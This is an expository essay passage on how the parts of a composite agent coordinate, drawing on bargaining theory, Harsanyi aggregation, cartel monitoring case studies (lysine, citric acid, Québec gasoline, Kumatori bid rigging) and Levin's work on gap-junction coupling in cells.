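One reply to the theorem is that the parts could prove their values instead of just reporting them. When proof is possible, the parts often reveal nearly everything without being required to. Those with favourable evidence show it, which makes silence look suspicious, so those with slightly less favourable evidence show theirs too, and so on. But a part may hold back if its proof would also reveal something that others could use against it.

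*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war. One country does not know whether the other's army is strong, so it may offer too little territory, and a strong opponent will then fight. The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover where its defences are weak, which would invite a sneak attack. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

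DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that reveals private information only to a counterpart whose own device will do the same and then carry out the agreed plan. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the counterpart. The strong country could then admit inspectors because the other side would already have bound itself not to exploit what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as the worst punishment would. A holder and a requester with values of 0.4 and 0.6 could reveal those values and trade at 0.5.

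This removes the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found, but each player must be able to verify the other's information and be sure that the other's device really controls its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe an implementation in programs that read one another's code. Because a player that shares its code may give away its secrets before receiving anything in return, they suggest letting copies of the players inspect each other inside a sealed environment that erases itself if a copy tries to leak anything. They state that no present human institution or AI system has the abilities their model assumes. Even with these devices, the players may settle on a bad equilibrium or fail to agree on which of several good ones is fair.

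The commenter who raised the theorem had anticipated this reply, saying that such contracts would probably take a lot of resources. In the example of the hour, the average gain from trade is 1/6 with full information and at most 9/64 without it, so perfect verification adds only 5/192, or about 0.026. The hour itself is worth 0.5 on average. If checking uses up more than about a twentieth of that value, the parts should keep their values private and accept the occasional missed trade. Verification is worth much more to the two countries, since it can prevent a war between them. Values may therefore stay private longest where the conflicts are small.

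The devices also bind both sides to act as agreed. In most repeated dealings, a part can secretly break its promise, a problem that cartels have to manage.

### One goal needs one set of beliefs

Even parts that know each other's values may not be able to merge into one maximiser. The usual argument that they can relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states it this way: if several people share the same beliefs about what each plan would lead to, any Pareto-efficient plan maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

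We can see why by plotting each of the household's possible plans as a point, with the husband's expected utility on one axis and the wife's on the other. Since the couple can always toss a coin between two plans, the points form a region with no dents in its edge. An efficient plan lies on the outer edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The line's slope gives the weights, and no other plan has a higher weighted sum of the two utilities. This is Udry's efficient household with a fixed λ.

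Now suppose the husband thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, and the wife thinks it is 0.2. They have 100 sacks of grain to divide, and each one's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he or she gets. An equal split gives each a utility of √50, or about 7.07. But they could agree that he takes everything if it rains and she takes everything if it doesn't. Each thinks this gives him or her a 0.8 chance of getting all 100 sacks, for an expected utility of 0.8 × √100 = 8, so both prefer the bet to the equal split.

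A merged agent with fixed weights and a single forecast would never choose this bet. Rain doesn't affect how much either spouse enjoys the grain, so the agent would divide it the same way in any weather. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved more generally in 1995 that, under fairly mild conditions, when people differ in both beliefs and values, no expected-utility maximiser can respect every preference they all share unless it adopts one person's preferences.

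Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that when two people with different beliefs build a machine to act for both, an efficient joint plan must shift the weight it gives each person. After each observation, the machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what it observed. If the spouses start with equal weights and it rains, the weights become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, in the husband's favor. With square-root utilities, the machine gives him about 94 of the 100 sacks. A second wet day, with the same forecasts, would make the weights 16 to 1. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows this rule.

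Such a machine is efficient according to the spouses' original estimates, but its priorities change with the weather, much as a household's do when λ changes with income. It would also need protection from its owners, because after a wet day the wife has lost most of her influence and would like to renegotiate.

### When pooling evidence restores agreement

Whether communication helps this couple depends on why they disagree. Suppose both started with a probability of 0.5 for rain. The husband then saw a sign of rain that is right four times in five, and the wife saw an independent and equally reliable sign of dry weather. If they tell each other what they saw, the two signs cancel and both return to 0.5. The bet is then worth 5 to each, so they prefer the equal split, which is worth 7.07. Because they now share beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies again, and one fixed set of weights can describe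 them both.

They may not even have to describe the signs. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates for some event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. When the husband hears that his wife is eager to bet against rain, he should suspect that she has seen something he hasn't, and lower his own estimate of the chance of rain.

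Aumann's result requires a common prior, meaning that the husband and wife would have given the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. If he is more pessimistic about the weather only because he grew up that way, they have no private evidence to exchange, and they can know each other's estimates and still want to bet. Pooling information can therefore resolve disagreements that come from different evidence, but may never resolve those that were there from the start.

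### Information that arrives too early

Sharing information can also destroy a bargain between parts that agree about everything, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971. Suppose the couple agree about the weather, and a fair coin will decide who gets all 100 sacks. Without an agreement, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, so an expected utility of 5. If they agree beforehand to split the grain evenly, each gets a utility of 7.07, so both should accept the split.

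If they see the coin before they have agreed, the winner already has a utility of 10 and gains nothing by sharing, and the loser has nothing to offer in return. Seeing the coin early lowers each spouse's expected utility, calculated before the toss, from 7.07 to 5, even though neither spouse lied or concealed anything and both know what happened.

The possibility of a secret look can cause the same problem. If the husband might have peeked at the coin, his wife has to wonder why he is proposing to share, because if he had peeked, he would propose it only if he had seen that he lost. She may therefore refuse, even if he never looked.

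The spouses can solve the problem by making a binding agreement before the toss, and can then look whenever they like. Timing matters in the same way for the efficient procedure for the hour of control. A requester would sign it before learning how much the hour is worth to it, but might refuse afterwards. Parts that read every result from a common memory as soon as it arrives must therefore make such agreements earlier than parts that learn the results later.

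## Cartels that exchange sales figures

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to restrict output or raise prices, as a single monopolist would. The members earn the most in total if everyone complies, but each could earn more by secretly undercutting the rest. No court will enforce the agreement, so the members have to enforce it themselves. Unlike Witsenhausen's controllers, cartel members have a reason to cheat. They can also hide both their values and their actions, whereas the parts that bargained over an hour of control could hide only their values.

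*Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) uses secret price cuts as the leading example in its study of cooperation under private monitoring. A firm can't see the discount that a rival gives a customer. It sees only its own sales, which may have fallen because of the discount or because customers needed less that month.

### Quotas, reports and forced purchases

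Lysine is an amino acid that makes pigs and poultry grow faster. In the early 1990s its five major producers formed a worldwide cartel that lasted until mid-1995. Sellers negotiated prices privately with each industrial buyer, so neither prices nor sales were public. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the members tried to monitor each other.

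Each company in the lysine cartel had a sales quota. For 1992 the quotas totaled 185,000 tons, of which Ajinomoto, the largest producer, had 73,500 and Cheil, the smallest, had 6,000. Every month the companies phoned or mailed their sales figures to Kanji Mimoto, an Ajinomoto employee, who put them into a spreadsheet for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs.

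Some members lied. Cheil later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, whose employee kept the records, hid 3,500 tons, about 5 percent of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors. An internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Harrington and Skrzypacz still judge the agreement largely successful.

The five largest producers of citric acid, a common food ingredient, ran a similar cartel from 1991 to 1995. They divided the market according to their average sales over the previous three years and reported their sales each month to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, one of the members. Swiss auditors checked the reports. At a meeting in November 1991, the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from a competitor, and it apparently did. According to Harrington and Skrzypacz, each member's production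 stayed very close to the plan.

The method is much older than these cartels. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, countries paid four dollars for each ton above their quota and received two dollars for each ton below it.

### Why a firm might report honestly

Forced purchases discourage a firm from overselling but also give it a reason to hide its sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz built a model to explain how such a cartel could survive. In the model, each of n firms pays z for every ton it reports selling, and the other firms split the payment equally.

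If there are five firms and the payment is $80 a ton, a firm that sells a ton pays $80, but it would have received $20 if a rival had sold that ton. Making the sale therefore costs the firm $100 on top of the cost of production. With n firms and a payment of z, this extra cost is n/(n − 1) times z. Each firm sets the price that earns it the most given the extra cost, which leads to high prices across the market even if no firm cares about the group's profit. In the real cartels, forced purchases worked much like these payments, because a firm that sells to a rival at a price above its costs profits from the sale.

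A firm that leaves a ton out of its report saves the $80. Invoices are no protection against this, since they can prove that a firm made a sale but not that it made no others. The model's remedy is to make the cartel more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. The probability of collapse is

φ(m) = β(M − m)(1 − δ)

where m is the total that the firms report, M is the highest possible demand, and δ is the weight a firm gives to next month's profits relative to this month's. The constant β is large enough that the higher risk of losing future profits outweighs the saving from a lie. Firms don't exaggerate their sales either, because the total might then exceed M, which would prove that somebody had lied.

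This works only if demand is fairly steady. In the simplest version of the model, average demand must be more than n − 1 times the gap between highest and average demand, where n is the number of firms. If every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, two firms meet this condition whenever the minimum is above zero. For five firms, the maximum must be less than 5/3 of the minimum. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this is realistic for commodities, since firms can anticipate most changes in demand, but the condition gets harder to meet as the number of firms grows.

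Even when every firm is honest, the cartel in this model sometimes collapses because customers happened to buy little. This happens because the firms don't know what total demand was. If they did, a shortfall in the reports would reveal a lie, and patient firms could easily keep the agreement going. Real cartels may not follow the model this closely. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that members ever discussed what would end their agreement.

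### Reports that can be checked only a year later

In many cartels, reliable figures on each member's sales came out after about a year, in annual reports or trade statistics. Monthly reports might then seem pointless, because a firm could cheat and lie about it each month without its rivals finding out until the reliable figures appeared.

*Facilitating collusion by exchanging non-verifiable sales reports* (Spector, 2015) argues that the reports help cartels collude because lies are easier to identify than price cuts. A firm whose annual sales turn out higher than expected may have undercut its rivals or been lucky, but if its sales turn out higher than it reported, it lied. The cartel can therefore threaten liars with a price war and seldom have to carry out the threat.

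Once members report honestly, they can correct an imbalance within a month. A firm that has sold too much briefly raises its prices so that the others can catch up. After a year of overselling, it would have to hold back for so long that it might prefer to leave the cartel, and only the threat of a price war would deter it from overselling. Spector shows that under some conditions firms can charge the monopoly price in every period if they exchange reports, but not if they wait for the official figures.

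### How two reports can check each other

Reports can be useful even if nobody verifies them. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) prove that in some repeated games the players can cooperate almost perfectly with cheap talk but not without it. Their main application is to two firms that can secretly cut prices.

The argument relies on similar firms tending to have good and bad months together. Suppose two firms charge the same price and each has a good month half the time. Their results agree 95 percent of the time because the same changes in demand affect both. If one firm secretly cuts its price, the other has a bad month 55 percent of the time instead of 50. Their results are also no longer correlated, so the cheater can't infer from its own sales how the other firm did.

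The victim can hardly detect this alone, because it would need about 400 months of sales, or 33 years, before a change from 50 to 55 percent stood out clearly from chance. But suppose both firms announce at the same moment, at the end of each month, whether their month was good or bad. An honest firm that had a good month expects its rival to announce one too, so telling the truth gives it the best chance of matching. The cheater has to guess, and its best guess, "bad", fails to match 45 percent of the time.

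A firm is deterred from cheating only if cheating raises its expected loss from a price war by at least as much as it gains, G. If a bad month triggers the war, each bad month must carry an expected loss of 20G, because cheating raises the chance of a bad month by only 5 percentage points. Half of all months are bad even when no one cheats, so honest firms would lose an average of 10G a month. If a mismatch triggers the war, an expected loss of 2.5G per mismatch is enough, because cheating raises the chance of a mismatch by 40 points.

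| What triggers a price war | Risk per month if both are honest | Risk per month if one cheats | Average monthly loss to an honest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has a bad month | 50% | 55% | 10G |
| The two reports differ | 5% | 45% | G/8 |

If cheating would add a fifth to a firm's monthly profit, the first arrangement would cost an honest firm twice its profit, so nobody would join. The second would cost it 2.5 percent of its profit. Neither firm can prove what it has learned, but they can now use each report to check the other.

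The scheme has three requirements. Each firm must be able to infer little about its rival's price from its own sales, or the firms would not need the reports. Their sales must rise and fall together when their prices match and stop doing so when one firm cheats. The firms must also care enough about future profits to fear a price war, although firms with almost unlimited patience could do without reports and wait until their own sales revealed the cheating.

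Awaya and Krishna also derive a limit on what players can achieve without talking. If a firm's price cuts hardly change what its rivals see, the rivals will hardly react, and the firm can go on cheating for a long time. So an agreement can survive without communication only if no member would gain much from abandoning it for good. How large that gain can be depends on how patient the players are and how well they can monitor each other. When monitoring is poor, the limit rules out most of the cartel's potential profit.

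With three or more firms, the others can also compare their evidence about who cheated. Matsushima and Kandori use this to make a firm's future profit independent of its own report, so that it gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. A small temptation might therefore be enough to make it lie. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, look instead for agreements in which every deviation that affects anyone, including a lie, lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. They find that broad cooperation is still possible if the messages, taken together, reveal that someone has deviated and distinguish one player's deviation from another's.

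### A gasoline cartel that had to stop talking

In 2004 Canada's Competition Bureau began investigating gasoline retailers in four cities in Québec. It tapped their phones and then searched their premises in May 2006, which made the investigation public. In *The Effect of Explicit Communication on Pricing*, Clark and Houde (2014) treat the searches as the moment the retailers stopped communicating. By September 2012 seven companies and 27 individuals had pleaded guilty.

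In Victoriaville, a city with 25 stations, the Bureau recorded an average of 65 calls for each price increase. A leader set the time and amount, and other stations checked that everyone followed. Price cuts took about 25 calls. The leader told stations to match the lowest price in the market but never go below it. When a station broke the agreement, the leader threatened it or renegotiated before resorting to a price war.

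A representative of Irving, one of the participating chains, told a counterpart at Couche-Tard, another participant, that Irving planned to stop its employees from discussing prices with competitors. The two agreed that managing gasoline prices would then be impossible and that they would have to pay people to drive around and look at the price signs.

Clark and Houde compared weekly prices at 125 stations before and after the searches. Six of the stations were in the four cities. The comparison group was another 81 stations elsewhere in the province, which had low margins and no sign of collusion. Margins in the four cities had averaged about 7 cents a litre. After the searches, they fell by about 2.25 cents, or 30 percent, relative to the comparison group. Price cuts became larger and more frequent, which suggests that the calls had mainly prevented undercutting when prices were falling.

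The remaining 38 stations were in places where prices had followed the same pattern as in the four cities, although nobody had direct evidence of a cartel there. Their margins fell by about 1 cent, or 15 percent. These stations may have had secret agreements of their own, or may have lowered prices to avoid suspicion. If the second explanation is right, fear of prosecution could also account for part of the fall in the four cities. The study is good evidence that the cartel raised prices, but weaker evidence about the effect of communication alone. It also includes only six stations from the cartel's territory. Clark served as an expert in a class action against the companies.

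The gas stations in this cartel displayed their prices on large signs, so members could catch cheaters more easily than the lysine producers could. They still thought they needed to talk. Much of their communication was about coordination, such as who should raise prices first and by how much.

### A regulator that published the discounts

Producers of ready-mixed concrete in Denmark used to give their customers secret discounts. In 1993 the Danish antitrust authority, which took the secrecy as a sign of weak competition, decided to publish the prices that firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. It hoped customers would shop around. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices for these grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year.

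Albæk and colleagues argue that the published figures let firms see each other's discounts, so a firm could no longer win customers with a secret offer. Prices around Aarhus also moved closer together. They considered whether a building boom or a shortage of capacity could have caused the price increase, and found little support for either.

Unlike the searches in Québec, the Danish policy changed what firms could see without making them fear prosecution, and it didn't require them to talk to each other. That makes it a cleaner test of visibility, but it is still mainly a comparison of prices before and after one event. The authority also published the figures to customers as well as competitors. If customers used them to find cheaper suppliers, the effect on the producers' ability to cooperate was larger than the price increase suggests.

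### Cartels that limit what their members can see

Members of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, passed around a calculator at their meetings. Each firm secretly added its own sales, and at the end everyone saw only the total. A firm could work out its own market share but not anyone else's. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and one type of plastic sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. These cartels were plainly illegal, so they can't have shared only totals to comply with the law.

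One explanation, from Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), is that better information helps a cartel catch cheaters and adjust its prices to market conditions, but also helps a member choose the best time and place to cheat. In the example of the spouses and the coin, early information prevented a bargain, whereas here it helps a member decide when to break one already in force.

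The third effect dominates when firms divide the market by territory. In a cartel for choline chloride, an additive for animal feed, the European and North American producers agreed to leave each other's markets. A firm will notice if a rival starts selling in its home market, and it can set its own prices without knowing how business is going abroad. Detailed figures from the other territories therefore add little to monitoring or coordination, but a firm can use them to judge which territory is worth entering.

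Suppose a one-time raid on a rival's territory would earn 10 in a boom and 2 in a slump, and the two are equally likely. A firm that raids loses future cartel profits worth 7. If it can't tell whether the rival's market is in a boom or a slump, it expects a raid to earn 6, so it doesn't raid. Now suppose booms and slumps continue into the next month 80 percent of the time, and the firms exchange detailed sales figures. When the figures show a boom last month, the firm expects a raid to earn 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, which is more than 7, so it breaks the agreement.

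The danger is smaller if the firms are more patient. If they valued their future profits at 9, they could safely see everything. The danger also disappears if last month's demand doesn't help predict this month's, since a raid would then always have an expected value of 6. Sugaya and Wolitzky find the same pattern in worked examples where monitoring and coordination also matter. The best amount of information for the cartel rises with patience and falls as demand becomes more persistent.

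More information can hurt a cartel because nobody can make a firm ignore what it has learned privately. The older argument that it never hurts applies only if every firm sees the same figures and acts only on what they all see, since the members can then agree to respond as they would to vaguer figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that secrecy can be necessary even if costs and demand never change. The history of the agreement may make cheating more tempting at certain times, and a firm that knows the details can tell when.

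Sugaya and Wolitzky describe their evidence from real cartels as suggestive. Cartels that divided territories were somewhat more likely to share only totals, but the correlation was weak. In companion papers, they also identify conditions under which full transparency is best for cooperation, which hold in some standard models of firms that compete on price or quantity. Whether sharing more information helps a cartel therefore depends on whether the information is more useful for detecting cheating or for cheating.

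### A secret bid in Kumatori

The Japanese town of Kumatori awarded construction contracts to the lowest bidder in sealed-bid auctions. Until 2007, a group of more than 20 local contractors took turns winning. Officials leaked the highest price the town would accept, and the designated winner bid just below it while the others bid slightly more. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) uses court records to study how the cartel worked.

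In August 2006 five members of the cartel bid to rebuild a public housing complex called Ohara Residences. The project was about 17.5 times the size of the ones they usually bid on, so a contractor could gain far more than usual by breaking the cartel's agreement. An intermediary told the losers what to bid but kept the winner's bid from them. The gap between the two lowest bids was 11.4 percent of the town's maximum price, compared with an average of 0.94 percent in other auctions. According to the court, the winner bid so low to make its bid hard for the others to guess.

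Kawai and colleagues explain why secrecy can raise a cartel's profits when the temptation to cheat is large. Suppose the town will pay at most 100 million yen more than the building costs, and a contractor who breaks the agreement loses future profits worth 50 million. If the others know the winner's bid, it can't be more than 50 million above cost. At 80 million above cost, for instance, any of them could bid slightly less, win the contract and gain nearly 80 million, while losing only 50 million in future profits.

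If the bid is secret, the winner can choose it at random. The best rule makes the probability that the bid exceeds any amount b equal to 50/b, for amounts between 50 and 100 million. The winner then asks for the full 100 million half the time and for something lower otherwise. A rival who bids 80 million has a 62.5 percent chance of winning, so it expects to gain 50 million, exactly what it would lose. The same is true of any other bid in the range. Since nobody has a reason to cheat, the winner's profit averages

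50 + 50 · ln(100/50) ≈ 85 million yen

instead of 50 million. Larger profits also make membership in the ring more valuable, which strengthens the deterrent further.

Ohara Residences is a single auction, and the winner could also have bid too low because it misjudged an unusually large project. But the court's account of the motive supports Kawai and colleagues' explanation, as do the ring's careful efforts to keep the losers uninformed.

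The ring's members had to share some information. The losers had to know who was supposed to win and what they should bid themselves, and the others could punish a contractor for cheating only if they found out about it afterwards. But the losers could not know in advance the number they would have to beat. An agent's parts may therefore cooperate better if they can see what the others have done but not what the others are about to do.

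### One price, several goals

A company that bought lysine in 1993 was in practice dealing with one seller, but cartels still differ from monopolists. A company that owned all five citric acid producers would make each ton wherever it was cheapest, whereas the citric acid cartel gave each member a share based on its past sales. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, cartel members sometimes have to start a price war with each other after a month of weak demand, which a monopolist would never do.

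The members don't even agree on what the cartel should do. In the lysine cartel, Ajinomoto and Sewon recommended exclusive territories, but Archer Daniels Midland pushed through worldwide quotas. Clark and Houde (2013), in a companion study of the Québec gasoline cartel, describe low-cost firms that disagreed with the others about the right price. The cartel kept them in by letting them raise their prices later than everyone else, which brought them extra customers during the delay. The members had bargained over prices and could do so again, so a change in their bargaining power could change what the cartel pursued.

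By the definition of coherence used for households, a cartel is coherent only about a few things, mainly price and volume, and only while each member expects to gain from complying. The reports and forced purchases change what is profitable for a member, but the member still pursues its own profit rather than the group's. That is why Ajinomoto could keep the cartel's records while hiding 3,500 tons from it.

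The known cases probably make cartels look more dependent on communication than they are. Firms that leave spreadsheets and phone records are easier to prosecute than firms that coordinate silently, and the Danish concrete producers may have needed only a published price list. But in Québec, the members could not restore their agreement after the searches. Clark and Houde report that stations in the four cities tried a few times to bring back their old margins. The owners knew the routine and evidently still wanted the money, but each time prices fell back to the legal minimum.

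## Cells that share signals through gap junctions

Gap junctions connect many neighbouring cells in an animal's body, letting them share signals directly. They form channels that run from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next, and each cell supplies half of each channel. Ions and small molecules can pass through, but proteins and DNA are too large. The cells can open and close the channels.

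Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, claims that gap junctions turn many small agents into one larger one. A cell is an agent only in the modest sense that it measures some aspect of its own state, such as its voltage, and acts to return it to a preferred level, called a setpoint. That is enough for the cell to be part of a composite agent.

### How a signal loses its origin

Cells also communicate by releasing hormones and other chemicals, which are detected by receptors on the outer surface of the receiving cell. That cell can therefore treat the signal as coming from outside and may ignore it. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, contrasts this with a signal that crosses a gap junction. If damage makes calcium surge inside one cell, the surge spreads through the open channel and calcium rises inside the neighbour too. The calcium carries no mark of where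 the surge began, so the neighbour responds as if the damage were its own. Levin calls this a kind of false memory for the neighbour but a true memory for the group, because the damage did happen to one of its members.

An open channel also makes it hard for a cell to hide its state or gain at its neighbour's expense. Changes in its calcium and voltage spread to the neighbour whether or not that helps the cell, and if it disrupts the neighbour's chemistry, the disturbance spreads back. Levin concludes that a cell can't cheat a neighbour it is physiologically coupled to.

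That conclusion is too strong. A cell that divides too often can crowd its neighbours, and this harm need not return to it through gap junctions, which carry only small molecules. A cell can also close its channels before it cheats. Even the claim that signals lose their origin is a hypothesis. A surge that enters at one edge of a cell might differ in place and timing from one that starts in the middle, and only experiments can show whether cells respond differently to the two.

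If Levin is right, coupling removes information about which cell did what, but the cells can still cooperate because the consequences reach all of them. Information helped the cartels in almost the opposite way, since the citric acid producers had to know which firm had oversold before they could make it buy from a competitor.

### Selfish cells that serve a larger self

Levin (2019) argues in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* that the cells of a healthy body are exactly as selfish as cancer cells or single-celled organisms, but that the self each one works for has grown to include its neighbours.

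Two rooms with separate heaters illustrate this. With the door shut, each thermostat controls the temperature of its own room. If someone opens the door without changing the settings on either thermostat, each one still responds only to the air beside it, but its heater now warms both rooms.

The same thing can happen with costs and benefits. Suppose a cell can spend 1 unit of energy to give its neighbour 3. If both cells help, each gains 2. But whatever the other does, each would gain more by keeping its own unit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose a fraction s of everything that happens to either cell, good or bad, passes to the other. The helper then gets back a share s of its neighbour's gain and bears only 1 − s of the cost, so helping pays if

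3s > 1 − s

which is true once s exceeds 1/4. If the cells share everything equally, s is 1/2, and a cell that spends 1 unit on helping comes out ahead by 1.

An open door can also create a conflict. If one room has a heater set to 22 degrees and the other an air conditioner set to 18, both machines may run all day, although neither interfered with the other while the door was shut. Coupling makes parts cooperate only if their setpoints are compatible. Cells in a body usually have compatible setpoints because they have the same genes and much the same chemistry.

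Levin relies on this similarity in a further hypothesis about stress. A cell far from its setpoints sends out stress signals, which disturb its neighbours because those cells use the same molecules for their own stress. If an organ is developing in the wrong place, the cells around it can reduce the stress they receive by letting it move. Together the cells correct the anatomy, although each is only relieving its own stress.

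### Goals that belong to the group

The best evidence that coupling affects what cells work toward comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece from the middle normally grows one head and one tail. Levin describes experiments that interfered with the worm's gap junctions or ion channels, which briefly altered the pattern of voltages across its tissues. Some worms then regrew with two heads. When experimenters cut these worms again in plain water, the pieces kept growing two heads, although their genes were unchanged. A different electrical treatment restored the normal form.

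A worm that still has one head can carry the altered pattern, which has no visible effect until someone cuts the worm. A single cell has no heads, so the setpoint for the number of heads must belong to the group. Levin argues that the tissue stores this setpoint as a pattern of voltages that the gap junctions help to maintain.

Groups of cells can also make a choice as a unit. In early embryos, cells on each side of the midline switch on genes specific to the left or the right. If experimenters disturb the signals that control this, a region may take on a left or right identity at random, but all its cells take on the same one.

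These experiments are evidence that shared signals solve coordination problems, as a shared memory did for Witsenhausen's controllers. They provide much less evidence about whether shared signals stop cheating, because no cell in them stands to gain at another's expense.

### Cancer as a loss of contact

Cancer is a better test of that, because cancer cells multiply at the body's expense. Levin describes cancer as a shrinking of the self. Oncogenes, genes that promote tumours, can close a cell's gap junctions. The isolated cell then treats the rest of the body as its environment, multiplying and moving to wherever conditions suit it. Its time horizon shrinks too. Healthy cells maintain a body for decades, but a tumour may kill its host, and itself, within a year.

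If this account is right, a change in signals alone should be able to make genetically normal cells behave like cancer, and the right signals should be able to prevent tumours even when an oncogene is present. Levin's group tested both predictions in tadpoles of the African clawed frog.

The inside of a resting cell is negatively charged relative to the outside. Depolarising the cell reduces this difference, and hyperpolarising the cell increases it. For the first prediction, the group used the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. *Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos Exhibit a Consistent Bioelectrical Left-Right Asymmetry* explains that the drug opens a type of chloride channel that glycine normally controls. Negatively charged chloride then leaves the cells that have this channel, which depolarises them. *A Novel Method for Inducing Nerve Growth via Modulation of Host Resting Potential*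 gives the chloride concentration as up to 60 millimolar inside tadpole cells and 10 millimolar in the animals' normal water. It also describes a control in which the group raised the concentration in the water to 65 millimolar to stop chloride from leaving the cells while the drug still held the channels open.

In genetically normal tadpoles, the depolarisation made pigment cells multiply, change shape and invade tissues where they don't belong, much as melanoma cells do. The group had depolarised a scattered population of other cells, which influenced the pigment cells from a distance through serotonin, a chemical messenger that reaches cells from outside. The result supports the claim that signals can trigger cancer-like behaviour without genetic damage, but it doesn't show what happens when gap junctions close.

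Levin also reports that the pigment cells converted in some treated animals and not in others, but that within any one animal they all did the same thing. He takes this as another example of cells deciding as a group. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that each cancer cell has gone back to living on its own, since these cells seem to have been responding to a common signal.

Catrupay-Valdebenito, Burgos and colleagues (2026), in *Ivermectin exposition during neurulation induces neural tube defects and neuromuscular alterations*, doubt that ivermectin causes the extra pigment through the glycine-controlled channels, and suggest P2X4, a channel that admits calcium. They kept frog embryos in the drug for seven hours while the neural tube was forming, and extra pigment appeared at concentrations of 0.5 micromolar and above, but not at 0.1. One of their reasons for doubting the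 glycine-controlled channels is that strychnine, which blocks them, did not have similar effects. This is weak evidence, because ivermectin opens those channels and strychnine keeps them closed. Calcium entering through P2X4 would also depolarise a cell, so voltage could matter on either explanation, but the real cause might be one of calcium's many other effects.

To test the second prediction, the group injected embryos with oncogenes, including a mutant form of the gene KRAS. A voltage-sensitive dye showed abnormal voltages in the affected cells, which had lost electrical contact with their neighbours. When the group also injected a hyperpolarising channel, fewer tumours formed. Levin stresses that the oncogene was still strongly present in tissue that developed normally. But a cell's voltage affects its own chemistry as well as its contact with other cells, so the experiment can't show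 that renewed contact prevented the tumours.

In 2015 Brook Chernet, Chris Fields and Levin reported that disrupting gap junctions in tadpoles with mutant KRAS made tumours less common, while adding extra gap-junction protein made them more common. Both effects are the opposite of what we would expect under the theory that cells become cancerous because they lose contact. One possible reason is that gap junctions carry harmful signals as readily as helpful ones, so extra sharing can spread the conditions in which tumours form.

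Older findings fit the broader idea that a cell's surroundings help determine whether it becomes cancerous. Levin notes that physical barriers between cells can cause cancer without prior genetic damage, and that embryonic tissue can make some cancer cells develop normally again. The evidence that signals between cells influence cancer is fairly good. The claim that cancer is a shrinking of the self remains an interpretation, and the gap-junction experiments don't clearly favour it.

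### Players that can merge and split

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the number of players is fixed. Levin points out that cells have two further moves that change this number, merging with a neighbour and splitting from it. An example in Nautilus is *Physarum*, a slime mould whose pieces can separate and fuse again. A small piece near some food can eat it alone, or rejoin the main mass first and share it. If the piece makes up a twentieth of the total and the food spreads evenly, it gets all the food by staying separate but only 5 percent by rejoining. Whether rejoining is a mistake depends on whose gains one counts, and rejoining changes who can be counted, because the piece no longer exists separately to be worse off.

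Shreesha, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin built these moves into a model in *Extending Iterated, Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma to Understand Multicellularity* (2025). As in many earlier models, players have positions in space and meet repeatedly, but *Transcendental model selection* notes that their number and boundaries can change. The model is meant to explain how separate cells could form multicellular structures. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) discusses cancer and slime moulds as cases that call for games of this kind.

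Whether cells can disconnect matters for Levin's claim that coupled cells can't cheat. In the energy example, helping was worthwhile once the cells shared more than a quarter of each outcome, but that assumed neither cell could reduce the sharing. Suppose both cells are helping and each gains 2 per round. If one closes its channels and stops helping, it gains 3 per round for as long as its neighbour continues to help. So even when coupling makes cheating unprofitable, a cell can still gain by disconnecting. A cartel can start a price war to punish a firm that leaves, but coupling itself imposes no penalty on a cell that disconnects.

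### When cells share too much

Levin says that cells must share enough signals to form a larger self, but that too much sharing turns them into a "homogenous soup". The parts are then too alike to specialise, and no layer of cells can process what another has detected.

Suppose the cells at a planarian's head end are at −20 millivolts and those at its tail end are at −60. If every channel between them stayed wide open, the two ends would drift toward a common voltage, perhaps around −40. Every cell would then have the same information, but the tissue would have lost the voltage difference that marks where the head belongs.

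The heart needs both strong and weak coupling between its cells. Its muscle cells have many gap junctions, which help them contract almost in unison. The cells of its natural pacemaker, which start each beat, connect only weakly to the surrounding muscle. If these connections were stronger, the much larger mass of muscle could hold the pacemaker near the muscle's resting voltage and prevent it from firing.

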